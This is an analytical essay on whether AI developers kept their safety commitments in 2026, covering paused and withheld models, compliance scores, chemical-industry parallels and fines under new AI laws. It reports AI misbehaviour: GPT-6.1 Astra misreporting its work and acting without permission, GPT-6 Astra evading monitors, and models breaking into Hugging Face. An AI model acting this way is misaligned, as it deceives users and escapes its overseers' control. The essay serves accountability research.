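Astra went on sale 27 days after the first warning. OpenAI had not announced a launch date, so an outsider cannot tell how much of that time was delay and how much was preparation it would have done anyway. OpenAI says it held back parts of the release as well as the development, so there was some delay. The large training run was on hold for at least ten days, from 18 to 28 August. OpenAI restarted it two days after publishing a post about the Hugging Face incident, according to the list on its *Security* page.

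The wait does not seem to have damaged OpenAI's competitive position. At launch, Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on most of the benchmarks in OpenAI's comparison, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* (Patience, 2026). OpenAI was also short of computing power that September, and a company that cannot serve all its customers loses less by launching a new product late. In early August, OpenAI's managers could not have been sure that the delay would do so little harm, but they knew much more than outsiders did about the company's rivals and its chips.

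The Hugging Face incident must have made rushing unusually risky just when the halt rule took effect, because a second break-in so soon after the first could have brought lawsuits, lost contracts and harsh new laws. A lab that cared only about its own interests could therefore have made much the same decision as one that considered itself bound by the rule.

The partial pause is also hard to interpret because a bound lab might have read "halt further development" as requiring a stop to all work on Astra or only a partial pause. Suppose an outsider starts with a 50 per cent probability that OpenAI is bound, and a pricing lab would choose a partial pause with a probability of 0.6. If a bound lab would probably have stopped all work, and would choose a partial pause with a probability of only 0.3, the outsider should lower the estimate to 33 per cent. If a bound lab would probably have read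 the rule as OpenAI did, and would choose a partial pause with a probability of 0.8, the outsider should raise the estimate to 57 per cent. The pause therefore changes the estimate only moderately, and the direction depends on what the rule means.

OpenAI would have found the rule harder to keep if adequate safeguards had taken a year to build. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause when it expected the necessary security to take far more than a year. OpenAI faced a much shorter wait, and it wrote the standard for ending it.

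### The rewrite and the next threshold

OpenAI does not appear to have published a new framework by early December 2026. When it announced that Astra was Critical, the framework link in its *Path to Astra* still led to the April 2025 update. On 22 September, OpenAI used the existing levels to rate two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, as High in cybersecurity.

OpenAI has meanwhile published more about its safeguards. *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, divides them into three stages: research, use inside the company and use by customers. Training now takes place without an internet connection, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). If monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, the work stops automatically, and staff can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. In August,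 OpenAI aimed to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. Staff then had another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm was false, and were expected to pause the work if they couldn't.

These requirements are more precise than those OpenAI published before it released Astra. A future framework could turn them into a standard that outsiders can check, but it could also replace the instruction to halt with something more flexible, as Anthropic did in February. Comparing the old and new wording would show whether OpenAI wanted to keep the rule after having to apply it.

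The next test may come in biology, where the same halt rule applies. Astra scored below OpenAI's provisional warning levels on its new tests for Critical biological ability, though the company considers those levels difficult to set. OpenAI is already developing four detailed scenarios of how a model with that ability might cause harm, and it held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists that added to its list of possible safeguards. If OpenAI specifies a Critical standard for biology before any model reaches the threshold, the rule will not require it to halt. That would be a good outcome if the standard is demanding, but outsiders can judge whether it is only if OpenAI publishes it.

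## Models held back when no policy required it

Holding back a model is evidence about a developer's safety commitments only if the developer would have released the model without them. Similarly, if a man who has promised to give up drinking turns down a beer because he has to drive home, his refusal is weak evidence that he will keep the promise on a night when he can walk.

OpenAI's framework caused at least part of its pause on Astra in August. In four other cases in 2026, developers held back a model or a discovery without publicly citing their safety policies. These cases are little help in judging how the companies treat promises, but they are evidence of what a company will give up when it has no promise to keep. Outsiders have to consider other possible reasons for each decision, such as fear of lawsuits, a shortage of chips, a wish for publicity, government pressure, or a lack of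 demand. If one of these would have led almost any company to hold back, the restraint is as uninformative as a pause in which a company gives up almost nothing.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to sell to the public. The model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and exploit them without human help. Anthropic offered it to organisations that maintain important software, and allowed them to use it only for cybersecurity. Partners in the programme, Project Glasswing, included AWS, Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, according to the AI vendor WaveSpeed.

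Anthropic wrote in a footnote to its *System Card* (2026) that its decision to withhold Mythos Preview from general sale "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Under that policy, it had assessed the risks from known and new biological and chemical weapons, misaligned models and automated AI research, but not the risk that criminals would use the model for hacking. It concluded that catastrophic risk remained low, though it was less sure of this for AI research than with any earlier model, because Mythos Preview had improved faster than the previous trend. Staff had been using an early version since 24 February, the day Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause unilaterally. By its own assessment, Anthropic could have put the model on general sale in April without breaking any promise to withhold it.

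The policy did require Anthropic to publish a discussion of how such a capable model changed its view of the risks. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that the company missed the deadline.

Concern for other people explains the limited release fairly well, since most victims of a hacking tool would have been strangers to Anthropic. The danger was real. WaveSpeed reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found Mythos Preview to be the first model to complete its simulated takeover of a whole network. But announcing the danger also advertised the model, as OpenAI's Critical rating later did for Astra. By September, Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) observed that they were trying to convince investors that they were growing fast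 and to convince governments that their models were safe. Withholding Mythos Preview could have helped Anthropic with both investors and governments.

Anthropic may also have lacked the chips to serve everyone. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz found a later Anthropic model much slower and more expensive than Opus 4.8, and Mythos Preview may have been expensive to run too. But a company short of chips would normally raise its price or open a waiting list. It would have no obvious reason to restrict its partners to using the model for cybersecurity.

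Fear of liability is harder to rule out, because victims of a major attack might have sued. Government pressure is a weaker explanation. Anthropic let government organisations test the model but did not cite a government request as a reason for the limits.

By about mid-June, Anthropic had released a stronger model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 lacked those safeguards and was offered only to a small number of trusted partners, starting with those in Project Glasswing. Anthropic therefore kept advanced hacking abilities from the public even when it had a better product to sell. An outsider would expect this from a company with a stable standard, even an unwritten one.

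### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to the model it had launched that month. Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the company had planned to release it in October in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. Astra was better at finishing difficult tasks without help, but researchers testing it internally raised concerns.

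Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model was worse than its predecessor in two areas. She said it was not always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

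Zeff described the decision as a cancellation, while Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) called it a delay. OpenAI did cancel GPT-6.1, but its customers did not wait long for a better model. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers the replacement, is dated 17 November, two to seven weeks after the planned launch of GPT-6.1, depending on when in October OpenAI would have released it.

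Jain attributed the decision to test results, and it is not publicly established whether OpenAI's Preparedness Framework played any part. The framework's thresholds are for a model's capabilities and do not cover dishonesty towards users. But if GPT-6.1 shared its predecessor's Critical rating in cybersecurity, a tendency to misreport its actions could have made its safeguards inadequate. OpenAI could therefore have stopped the model under the framework or for other reasons.

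Whatever the rule was, safety researchers' objections stopped a valuable launch in this case. It is also easier to interpret than the August pause because the launch had a planned date.

The main alternative explanation is that GPT-6.1 had faults that would have put off customers. Businesses don't want an agent that lies about whether it finished a job or does things nobody approved, so cancelling the model may have protected sales as well as users. Mythos Preview had no such defect, since many customers would have liked a tool that found more flaws in their software. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 is therefore weaker evidence than Anthropic's decision in April that a developer cares about people who aren't its customers.

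OpenAI also had unusually strong political reasons for caution. *OpenAI Scraps Rollout of New Model over Safety Concerns* (lamplighter, 2026), a forum post that reproduces part of a BBC report, notes that June incidents involving OpenAI's models had become public only the previous week. The day after the cancellation, OpenAI and five other companies signed the voluntary accord with President Trump that Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, call the White House Accord. An agent that exceeded its instructions in October could have caused OpenAI serious legal and political trouble. A shortage of computing power may have made it easier to give up another large model, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI publicly accused its own model of deception.

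OpenAI's standard is also unclear. Jain compared GPT-6.1 with its predecessor, and OpenAI had started selling GPT-6 Astra even though the model could sometimes evade the company's monitors. If a new model only has to be no worse than the last one, the standard depends on what the company has already released.

### GPT-5.6 and the government's requests

In June 2026 OpenAI announced three models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, but did not release them to the public. The Trump administration had asked it to start with a small group of partners, according to SiliconANGLE's *As OpenAI staggers GPT-5.6 rollout for government vetting, it may delay IPO* (2026). The government approved around 20 organisations, which OpenAI did not name. The government was concerned about cybersecurity, according to Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026). Separately, OpenAI limited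 who could use Sol for advanced security work, and it kept those limits after the public launch.

OpenAI released the models on 9 July, about two weeks after announcing them. Altman said the company had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration, and praised the government's technical ability. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) quotes these remarks but doesn't list the changes. If the changes improved the safeguards, OpenAI had been ready to launch with safety work unfinished, and the government found it.

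OpenAI had little freedom to refuse the two-week delay. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that two weeks before OpenAI announced GPT-5.6, the government had forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers. On the day of the announcement, the government allowed Anthropic to offer Mythos 5 to roughly 100 companies and federal agencies, and Fable 5 returned a few days later. Ayres and Braithwaite expected persuasion to work best when a regulator could stop a firm from operating, and the government had just stopped a competitor from selling its main products. Even a company that cared only about money would probably have agreed to the delay.

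OpenAI called the arrangement temporary and said it did not want government control of access to become the norm. This objection suggests that the company would have launched sooner if the government had not intervened. It doesn't show that OpenAI was careless about risk, because a company may sincerely believe that officials are bad at choosing customers.

### The withheld cryptographic attacks

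While testing unreleased models in the second half of 2026, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and announced them on 5 December. Their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) did not name the affected algorithms, and the companies said they would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They had also restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their strongest models, and begun adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

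The companies did not mention the Responsible Scaling Policy or the Preparedness Framework, but they said they had consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, linked the companies' responsible conduct to the promises they had made in the White House Accord. Clayton had an interest in showing that the Accord worked, and the companies did not give it as their reason for holding back the models.

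Anthropic's earlier decisions offer some evidence about which cause is more likely. In July it published two attacks that its researchers found with Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, and the other worked against a shortened version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). In late November the company also described a theoretical attack on newer standards, but outside cryptographers considered the attack impractical. Anthropic therefore published attacks that could do little harm and withheld those that affected cryptography in use. This pattern fits a standard based on danger, but it fits government influence almost as well, since officials would care most about the same discoveries.

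Both companies also had self-interested reasons to withhold the methods. They are hurrying to move their own systems to unaffected cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned. Publishing the methods now might have helped someone attack them before they finished, and it would have angered customers and invited lawsuits. They still got publicity by announcing that their models had made the discoveries, so they gave up little by keeping the details private.

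Secrecy may protect the public here, but until somebody names an algorithm, people who run encrypted systems have to guess whether the problem affects them. On 2 December the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat", but in a joint statement with two other federal bodies the same day it reported no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) criticises the companies and officials for keeping the knowledge to themselves. Bitcoin was trading near $43,200 on 5 December, down more than a quarter from four days earlier, and its owners still did not know whether the mathematics behind its signatures was safe.

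### What the companies gave up

| Held back | How long | What the company could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | About two months until Fable 5, which blocks advanced hacking | Use the model internally and offer it to selected partners |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Permanently, but a replacement came two to seven weeks after the planned date | Sell GPT-6 Astra and work on the replacement |
| GPT-5.6 | About two weeks | Serve around 20 approved organisations |
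| Cryptographic methods | No end date announced | Protect its own systems and announce the discoveries |

Neither company has published an estimate of the revenue it lost. Shares in SoftBank, an OpenAI investor, fell in June after news of the restricted launch, but SiliconANGLE links the fall to Altman's remark in the same meeting that OpenAI might delay its share sale until 2027. The fall therefore can't be used to estimate what the restriction cost.

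The cost of a delay depends on what competitors are selling in the meantime, so its length is also a poor guide. When OpenAI held back GPT-5.6, the government was also restricting Anthropic's best models, so OpenAI risked losing fewer customers to its closest rival. Meta and SpaceXAI released updated models the week GPT-5.6 came out, but they were still trying to catch up. Anthropic probably gave up the most with Mythos Preview, because it withheld its strongest product on its own initiative and for longer. But it could still use the model for its own research and keep selling Claude Opus 4.6.

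### A company that needs no rule, or one that holds back when it suits

On a generous interpretation, Anthropic and OpenAI are citizen firms that go beyond their written promises. No one writing a policy can foresee every danger, and Anthropic's policy did not require it to withhold Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking abilities. A company that treated its policy as its only responsibility would have sold the model to anyone. OpenAI likewise rejected GPT-6.1 for faults that its capability thresholds do not measure. If a company's leaders can be relied on to act this way, gaps in its policy matter less.

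The critical interpretation is that these companies hold back when they find the sacrifice acceptable, and that their freedom to decide is the problem. If Anthropic had made Mythos Preview generally available, or OpenAI had released GPT-6.1, outsiders could not have pointed to a clear promise that the company had broken. Senator Chris Van Hollen welcomed the cancellation of GPT-6.1, but complained that without mandatory standards "we're just trusting the AI giants to do the right thing".

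Both interpretations can be true of the same company. Its managers may care about strangers enough to give up two months of sales, but not two years. The 2026 cases, especially the Mythos Preview decision, make it hard to believe that either developer ignores safety whenever no rule applies. But no product delay lasted long enough to show what either developer would do if holding back a model meant losing its place among the leading developers.

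A company can make its restraint more informative by turning an improvised decision into a rule. OpenAI could write into its new framework that it will not release a model that deceives users more than a stated amount, and Anthropic could set a threshold for hacking. A company that intends to make the same decision next time would risk little beyond drafting the rule badly, while one that wants to decide each time based partly on expected sales has more reason to leave its standard unwritten.

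## Small promises kept, missed and disputed

Developers also make many smaller promises, such as publishing a system card with each major model or sharing warnings with other companies. These are easy to check and apply much more often than a promise to pause. OpenAI's rule for Critical models first mattered in August 2026, sixteen months after the company published it, but OpenAI has committed to publishing a safety report several times a year.

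Keeping a promise this easy proves little, but breaking one suggests that the company was badly run or did not mean to comply.

### Scoring the White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, gave the Biden administration eight voluntary commitments on AI. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what all sixteen had done by the end of 2024. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and gave each company a point for every item that its own publications showed it had done. Two researchers scored each company separately, and the whole group settled their disagreements.

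The average score was 53.3 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83.3 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 76.7. Apple came last with 13.3. The companies did much better on some items than on others:

| What the companies promised | Companies with public evidence of doing it (out of 16) |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
| Report what people should not use the models for | 15 |
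| Share safety information with other companies | 9 |
| Test for every kind of risk on the White House's list | 2 |
| Share safety information with governments | 2 |
| Give trust and safety teams resources or authority | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Support efforts to help citizens understand AI | 0 |

Every company reported what its models can do, which is also how it advertises them. This promise was shallow, in the sense Downs and colleagues applied to treaties, because the companies would have reported this anyway. Giving a safety team real authority requires more of a company, and only Google and Inflection showed that they had done it.

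Expense doesn't explain every failure, though. OpenAI lost points for not adequately reporting its models' limitations or suitable uses, which it could have fixed with a few paragraphs. That looks more like inattention or strict grading than a calculated choice.

A score of zero means the researchers found no public evidence of compliance, and only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. Eleven companies scored zero for protecting model weights, but a company with good defences has reason not to describe them, and some of the eleven do little model development. Wang and colleagues give the average for this commitment as 17 per cent in the abstract and 22.9 per cent in the results. The higher figure must be a mistake, because eleven zeros and five scores of at most two-thirds cannot average more than 21 per cent.

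Other choices made the scores too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for watermarking AI-generated images and audio, although only eight of the sixteen make models that produce either. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting child sexual exploitation. The two scorers also initially agreed on only 75.6 per cent of the items, compared with the roughly 50 per cent expected from coin tosses. The scores are therefore a better measure of how much companies disclose about their work than of how often they keep their commitments.

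### The Seoul commitments and the AI Safety Index

The promise to publish a safety framework is the easiest Seoul commitment to check, and six of the sixteen original signatories are missing from METR's list of published frameworks. Judging a framework's quality takes expertise. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. They used public evidence and a company survey, with a cut-off of 3 June, and the institute averaged their grades.

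Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers criticized the four highest-ranked companies for weakening or abandoning pledges to pause unilaterally, which they said had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the report as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it.

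Anthropic's overall score barely changed after it withdrew its promise to pause. On a scale where an A is worth 4, it scored 2.67 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) and 2.66 in July. Its grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B- over the same period. The reviewers liked the new policy's detail and its commitments to outside audits, but they also told Anthropic to reverse the change on pausing.

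These judgments are compatible because the reviewers graded the quality of a company's practices, not whether it had kept its promises. A developer can therefore improve its grade by replacing a strict promise with a thorough policy that requires less of it. But the index also reveals problems that a pure compliance score would miss. DeepSeek has no published framework to violate, and the Future of Life Institute gave it an F in that category. The reviewers also found that xAI has no procedure connecting its danger thresholds to decisions about release. If they are right, xAI could follow its policy perfectly and never hold back a model.

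### Missing and late safety reports

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers on 14 April 2025 without a system card. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025), the model beat some of the company's existing models on certain tests, particularly in programming. A spokesperson said that GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model", so it would not get a separate system card.

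This makes some sense, since a model no more dangerous than one already on sale adds little risk. But OpenAI also decides which of its models count as frontier models. It defended the omission openly, so it hadn't forgotten the report, and leaving it out saved only the work of writing it. Too little was at stake to tell whether OpenAI acted as a citizen firm that thought the paperwork pointless or as a calculating firm that expected few people to care.

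Google's lapse was more serious. On 25 March 2025 it made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to anyone for free, without publishing its safety tests. It boasted that the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Fortune (2025) noted this boast and reported critics' view that Google had broken its promises to the White House and at Seoul. According to *Open Letter Background Information*, an account of the case by the campaign group PauseAI, Google's head of product for Gemini said on 3 April that there was no report because the release was "experimental".

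Google then published a six-page model card. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called it "meager". Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate". The company promised a fuller technical report, which seems to have appeared in late June, about three months after the first release (Fortune, 2025). In August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of violating its Seoul commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).

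Google's excuse is weaker than OpenAI's, because the public can misuse an "experimental" model as easily as a finished one. Google also had more to gain from releasing its model before the report was ready, since the model may have been the most capable in the world.

How much Google gained by publishing late depends on when it finished its safety tests. If they were complete by 25 March, Google could have published the results that day and lost almost nothing, so the delay looks like disorganisation or indifference. If they weren't, waiting for them would have pushed the launch back by weeks, and going ahead looks much more like calculation. Google's internal test dates would show which happened.

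Late reports are also a poor test of whether a company's mistakes tend to benefit it, because even an incompetent company will rarely publish a safety report too early.

How people react to one lapse affects what we can infer from the next. In the earlier example of a lab that breaks an easy-to-keep promise, incompetence was the most likely explanation, at 62.5 per cent. That assumed a lab that treats its commitments as priced risks would break such a promise only one time in five, because people would notice and object. After GPT-4.1 and Gemini, such a lab might reasonably conclude that a missing report leads to little more than some critical articles. If it therefore breaks easy-to-keep promises half the time, pricing and incompetence become equally likely explanations for a breach, at about 45 per cent each.

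### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of skipping the protections against misalignment that its framework requires before large-scale internal use of a model with High cyber ability. These protections are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

Early that month, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. In the model's system card, OpenAI acknowledged having no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold. The Midas Project, the watchdog group, then pointed out that OpenAI did not appear to have put the misalignment safeguards in place. Since January, California law had required large developers to follow their own published frameworks, so the group argued that OpenAI had broken both its promise and the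 law.

Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported OpenAI's defence that the safeguards were necessary only if High cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its meaning in the system card. It also said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy. It based this on indirect tests and the judgment of its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, because it had no definitive way to measure that ability.

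Critics attacked both parts of this defence. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, whose president was also an AI Safety Index reviewer, had read the documents and said the rule "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not be sure the model lacked autonomy, since an older and weaker OpenAI model already ranked first on benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It added that if the rule really was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release, and the company had had about ten months to do so.

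California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No official finding on the complaint appears to have become public since.

The timing of the clarification is the strongest point against OpenAI. The autonomy condition narrows the rule, and OpenAI explained it in the report accompanying the first model that raised the question of whether the rule applied. Emails or training materials from 2025 would show whether staff had always understood the rule this way. If they had, OpenAI made a drafting mistake, which would fit the incompetent firm.

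OpenAI also handled two uncertainties in opposite ways. It treated the model as having High cyber ability as a precaution, though it could not prove this. It also could not prove that the model lacked long-range autonomy, but in that case it relied on indirect tests and did not apply the safeguards. A company that wanted to avoid obligations could have decided both questions in its own favour, so the High rating counts in OpenAI's defence. But OpenAI may have accepted the part of the rule for which it already had safeguards and avoided the rest.

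OpenAI had more to gain here than from omitting a system card. Nolan describes the model as part of an effort to regain the lead in AI programming tools, where a delay could have lost customers. Safeguards inside the company can also use a lot of computing power, as OpenAI found when it expanded its monitoring in August. Outsiders see little of what a model does inside the company, so a firm weighing gains against risks would be more tempted to skimp on this promise than on a system card. The case is therefore better evidence that OpenAI treated a promise as a priced risk than the two late or missing reports are, though an honest misreading would have looked much the same from outside.

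In July, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, experts again questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented the misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use, according to Fortune (2026). The break-in doesn't settle who was right in February, because testers had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards beforehand, but it makes the disputed safeguards harder to dismiss as a formality.

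### What happened when chemical companies made promises

The chemical industry has a much longer record. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. Most of the public did not distinguish one chemical company from another. In 1989 the industry's American trade association created Responsible Care, a set of environmental and safety rules that all its members had to adopt.

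The rules included more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. Members had to reduce their waste continually, for example, but each chose by how much, and a programme to save office paper could count. Every year members assessed their own progress and sent in a report signed by the chief executive. One board member of the association called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

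King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used federal records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, between 1987 and 1996. They weighted the emissions by toxicity and compared each plant's total with the amount expected from a plant of that size in the same line of business.

The firms that joined tended to be large, well known and dirtier than others in their sector, and they then improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant, but few firms joined or left during the period, so this comparison rested on few cases. None of their tests showed that membership helped. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by almost half in these years, but members improved no faster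 than they had before the programme began. King and Lenox suspect that membership worked as a "smoke screen", because outsiders could not tell the careful members from the careless ones.

Members might still have done even worse without the programme, if the firms that joined were the ones that found it hardest to clean up. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to remove this problem in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* Suppose local politics forces a company to clean up a plant in New Jersey, which makes joining Responsible Care cheaper. If the company joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too, for reasons unrelated to conditions in Louisiana. By looking for cases like this among 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, they could separate the effect of membership from the reasons for joining.

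They found that members' plants did not reduce their pollution per worker any more than similar plants outside the programme. In several versions of the analysis, membership raised toxicity-weighted air pollution by 7 to 9 per cent, enough to cancel out about a year of the average plant's progress.

Voluntary rules have worked better with a regulator behind them. King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees, who concluded that the American nuclear industry's association greatly reduced the risk of accidents. The association had fewer members, who competed less with each other, and it could turn to a federal regulator. It twice gave the regulator its own assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown.

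Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, reached a similar conclusion from American industrial sites covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Sites that had committed to regulate themselves were more likely to follow through if regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. Sites with a poor record of obeying the law, where the public most needed the promises kept, were significantly less likely to keep them.

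### Where the comparison with AI fails

Researchers could judge Responsible Care by its results because American law made factories report their toxic emissions. Nobody has equivalent figures for AI developers. The White House scores mostly reflect published evidence of good practice, and a company could score well while its models remained badly protected. Factories also pollute every day, so a decline in effort soon appears in the data, whereas a developer that neglected its safeguards against misalignment might see nothing go wrong for years.

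A comparison group is also hard to find. Thousands of chemical plants stayed outside Responsible Care, but nearly all the leading American AI developers have safety policies. The companies without one, such as DeepSeek, differ from them in too many other ways for a comparison to show what a policy changes.

Other differences are more encouraging. AI developers write their own policies, and the largest developers are few and well known, so the industry's shared reputation shields each of them less. The missing Gemini report, for example, embarrassed Google rather than AI companies in general. In the White House scores, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for leading developers, averaged 74.4 per cent, while the other companies averaged 40.7. This is the reverse of the chemical pattern, although the gap may exist because large companies publish more.

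Responsible Care later became stricter. It had no outside certification before 2002, but members must now hire third-party auditors, according to the American Chemistry Council's *Driving Safety & Sustainability for the Chemical Industry*. King and Lenox had suggested that self-regulation may need "informed outsiders" who can investigate a company and penalize it for what they find. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, the Midas Project could embarrass OpenAI but had to work from public documents. OpenAI's new embedded assessors will see much more but cannot stop a release.

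## What breaking a promise costs a developer

A developer that breaks its own safety policy may lose staff, customers and political goodwill. It may also have to pay a fine, though no American AI law imposed one until 2026. In Becker's formula, these losses deter the developer only in proportion to the chance that somebody finds out.

### Fines in California, New York and the European Union

California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, update it every year and report their assessments of catastrophic risk to the state, according to the law firm ZwillGen (2025). The state's attorney general enforces the act, according to another law firm, Morrison Foerster (2025). The act sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be, and an analysis for a California Assembly committee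 called its reliance on transparency a "very light-touch approach."

The act does require a large developer to follow its published framework. The attorney general can seek a penalty if the developer departs from the framework or makes a materially false statement about complying with it. The maximum is $1 million per violation, according to the law firm Steptoe. Whistleblowers can sue over retaliation, but nobody else, including people harmed by a model, can sue under the act. A developer may rewrite its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

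New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and legislators then amended it to follow California's law closely. The European Union's AI Act instead requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, whatever their own policies promise. Most leading developers try to show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, under which they write and carry out a safety framework. Departing from that framework makes it harder for a developer to prove that it met its duties, though it is not an offence in itself.

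| Law | When fines begin | Maximum fine | Can regulators fine a developer for breaking its own policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | $1 million per violation | Yes, if it broke the framework it published under the act |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | Yes, on similar terms |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | August 2026 | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Only if the breach also violates the act |

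The enforcement record is too short to show how often regulators will use these powers. California's attorney general has announced no finding on the best-known complaint under SB 53, which concerns GPT-5.3-Codex. European officials gained the power to fine model developers only four months ago.

### What the fines amount to

For a company with revenue of $30 billion a year, California's maximum fine equals about 18 minutes of revenue. The fixed American fines matter less as a company grows, but the European maximum always equals about 11 days of revenue.

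| Annual revenue | California maximum | New York maximum, repeat violation | EU maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | 18 minutes of revenue | 53 minutes | $0.9 billion |
| $60 billion | 9 minutes | 26 minutes | $1.8 billion |
| $100 billion | 5 minutes | 16 minutes | $3 billion |

In the earlier example, Heron's developer would gain $300 million by launching its unready model at once. It estimated a one-in-five chance of exposure, which would cost it $500 million in lost contracts and staff, so its expected loss was $100 million. If exposure also brought California's maximum fine for one violation, $1 million, the expected loss would rise by $200,000 and still be well below the gain.

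If the developer has revenue of $30 billion, the maximum European fine adds $180 million to the expected loss, bringing it to $280 million, which is still less than the gain. If the chance of exposure rises from one in five to one in four, the expected loss reaches $350 million and exceeds the gain. But regulators seldom impose the maximum. A fine of $300 million, a third of the maximum, would bring the expected loss to $160 million at a one-in-five chance of exposure.

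California's fine could be larger than it looks if a court counted one unsafe launch as many violations, such as one for each day the model was on sale. But if a developer worried only about fines and had a one-in-five chance of being exposed, the fines would have to total $1.5 billion, or 1,500 violations, to cancel out a gain of $300 million.

### The legal document and the voluntary policy

SB 53 applies to the framework a developer publishes to comply with the act, which does not have to be its best-known safety policy. OpenAI and Anthropic now keep the two as separate documents.

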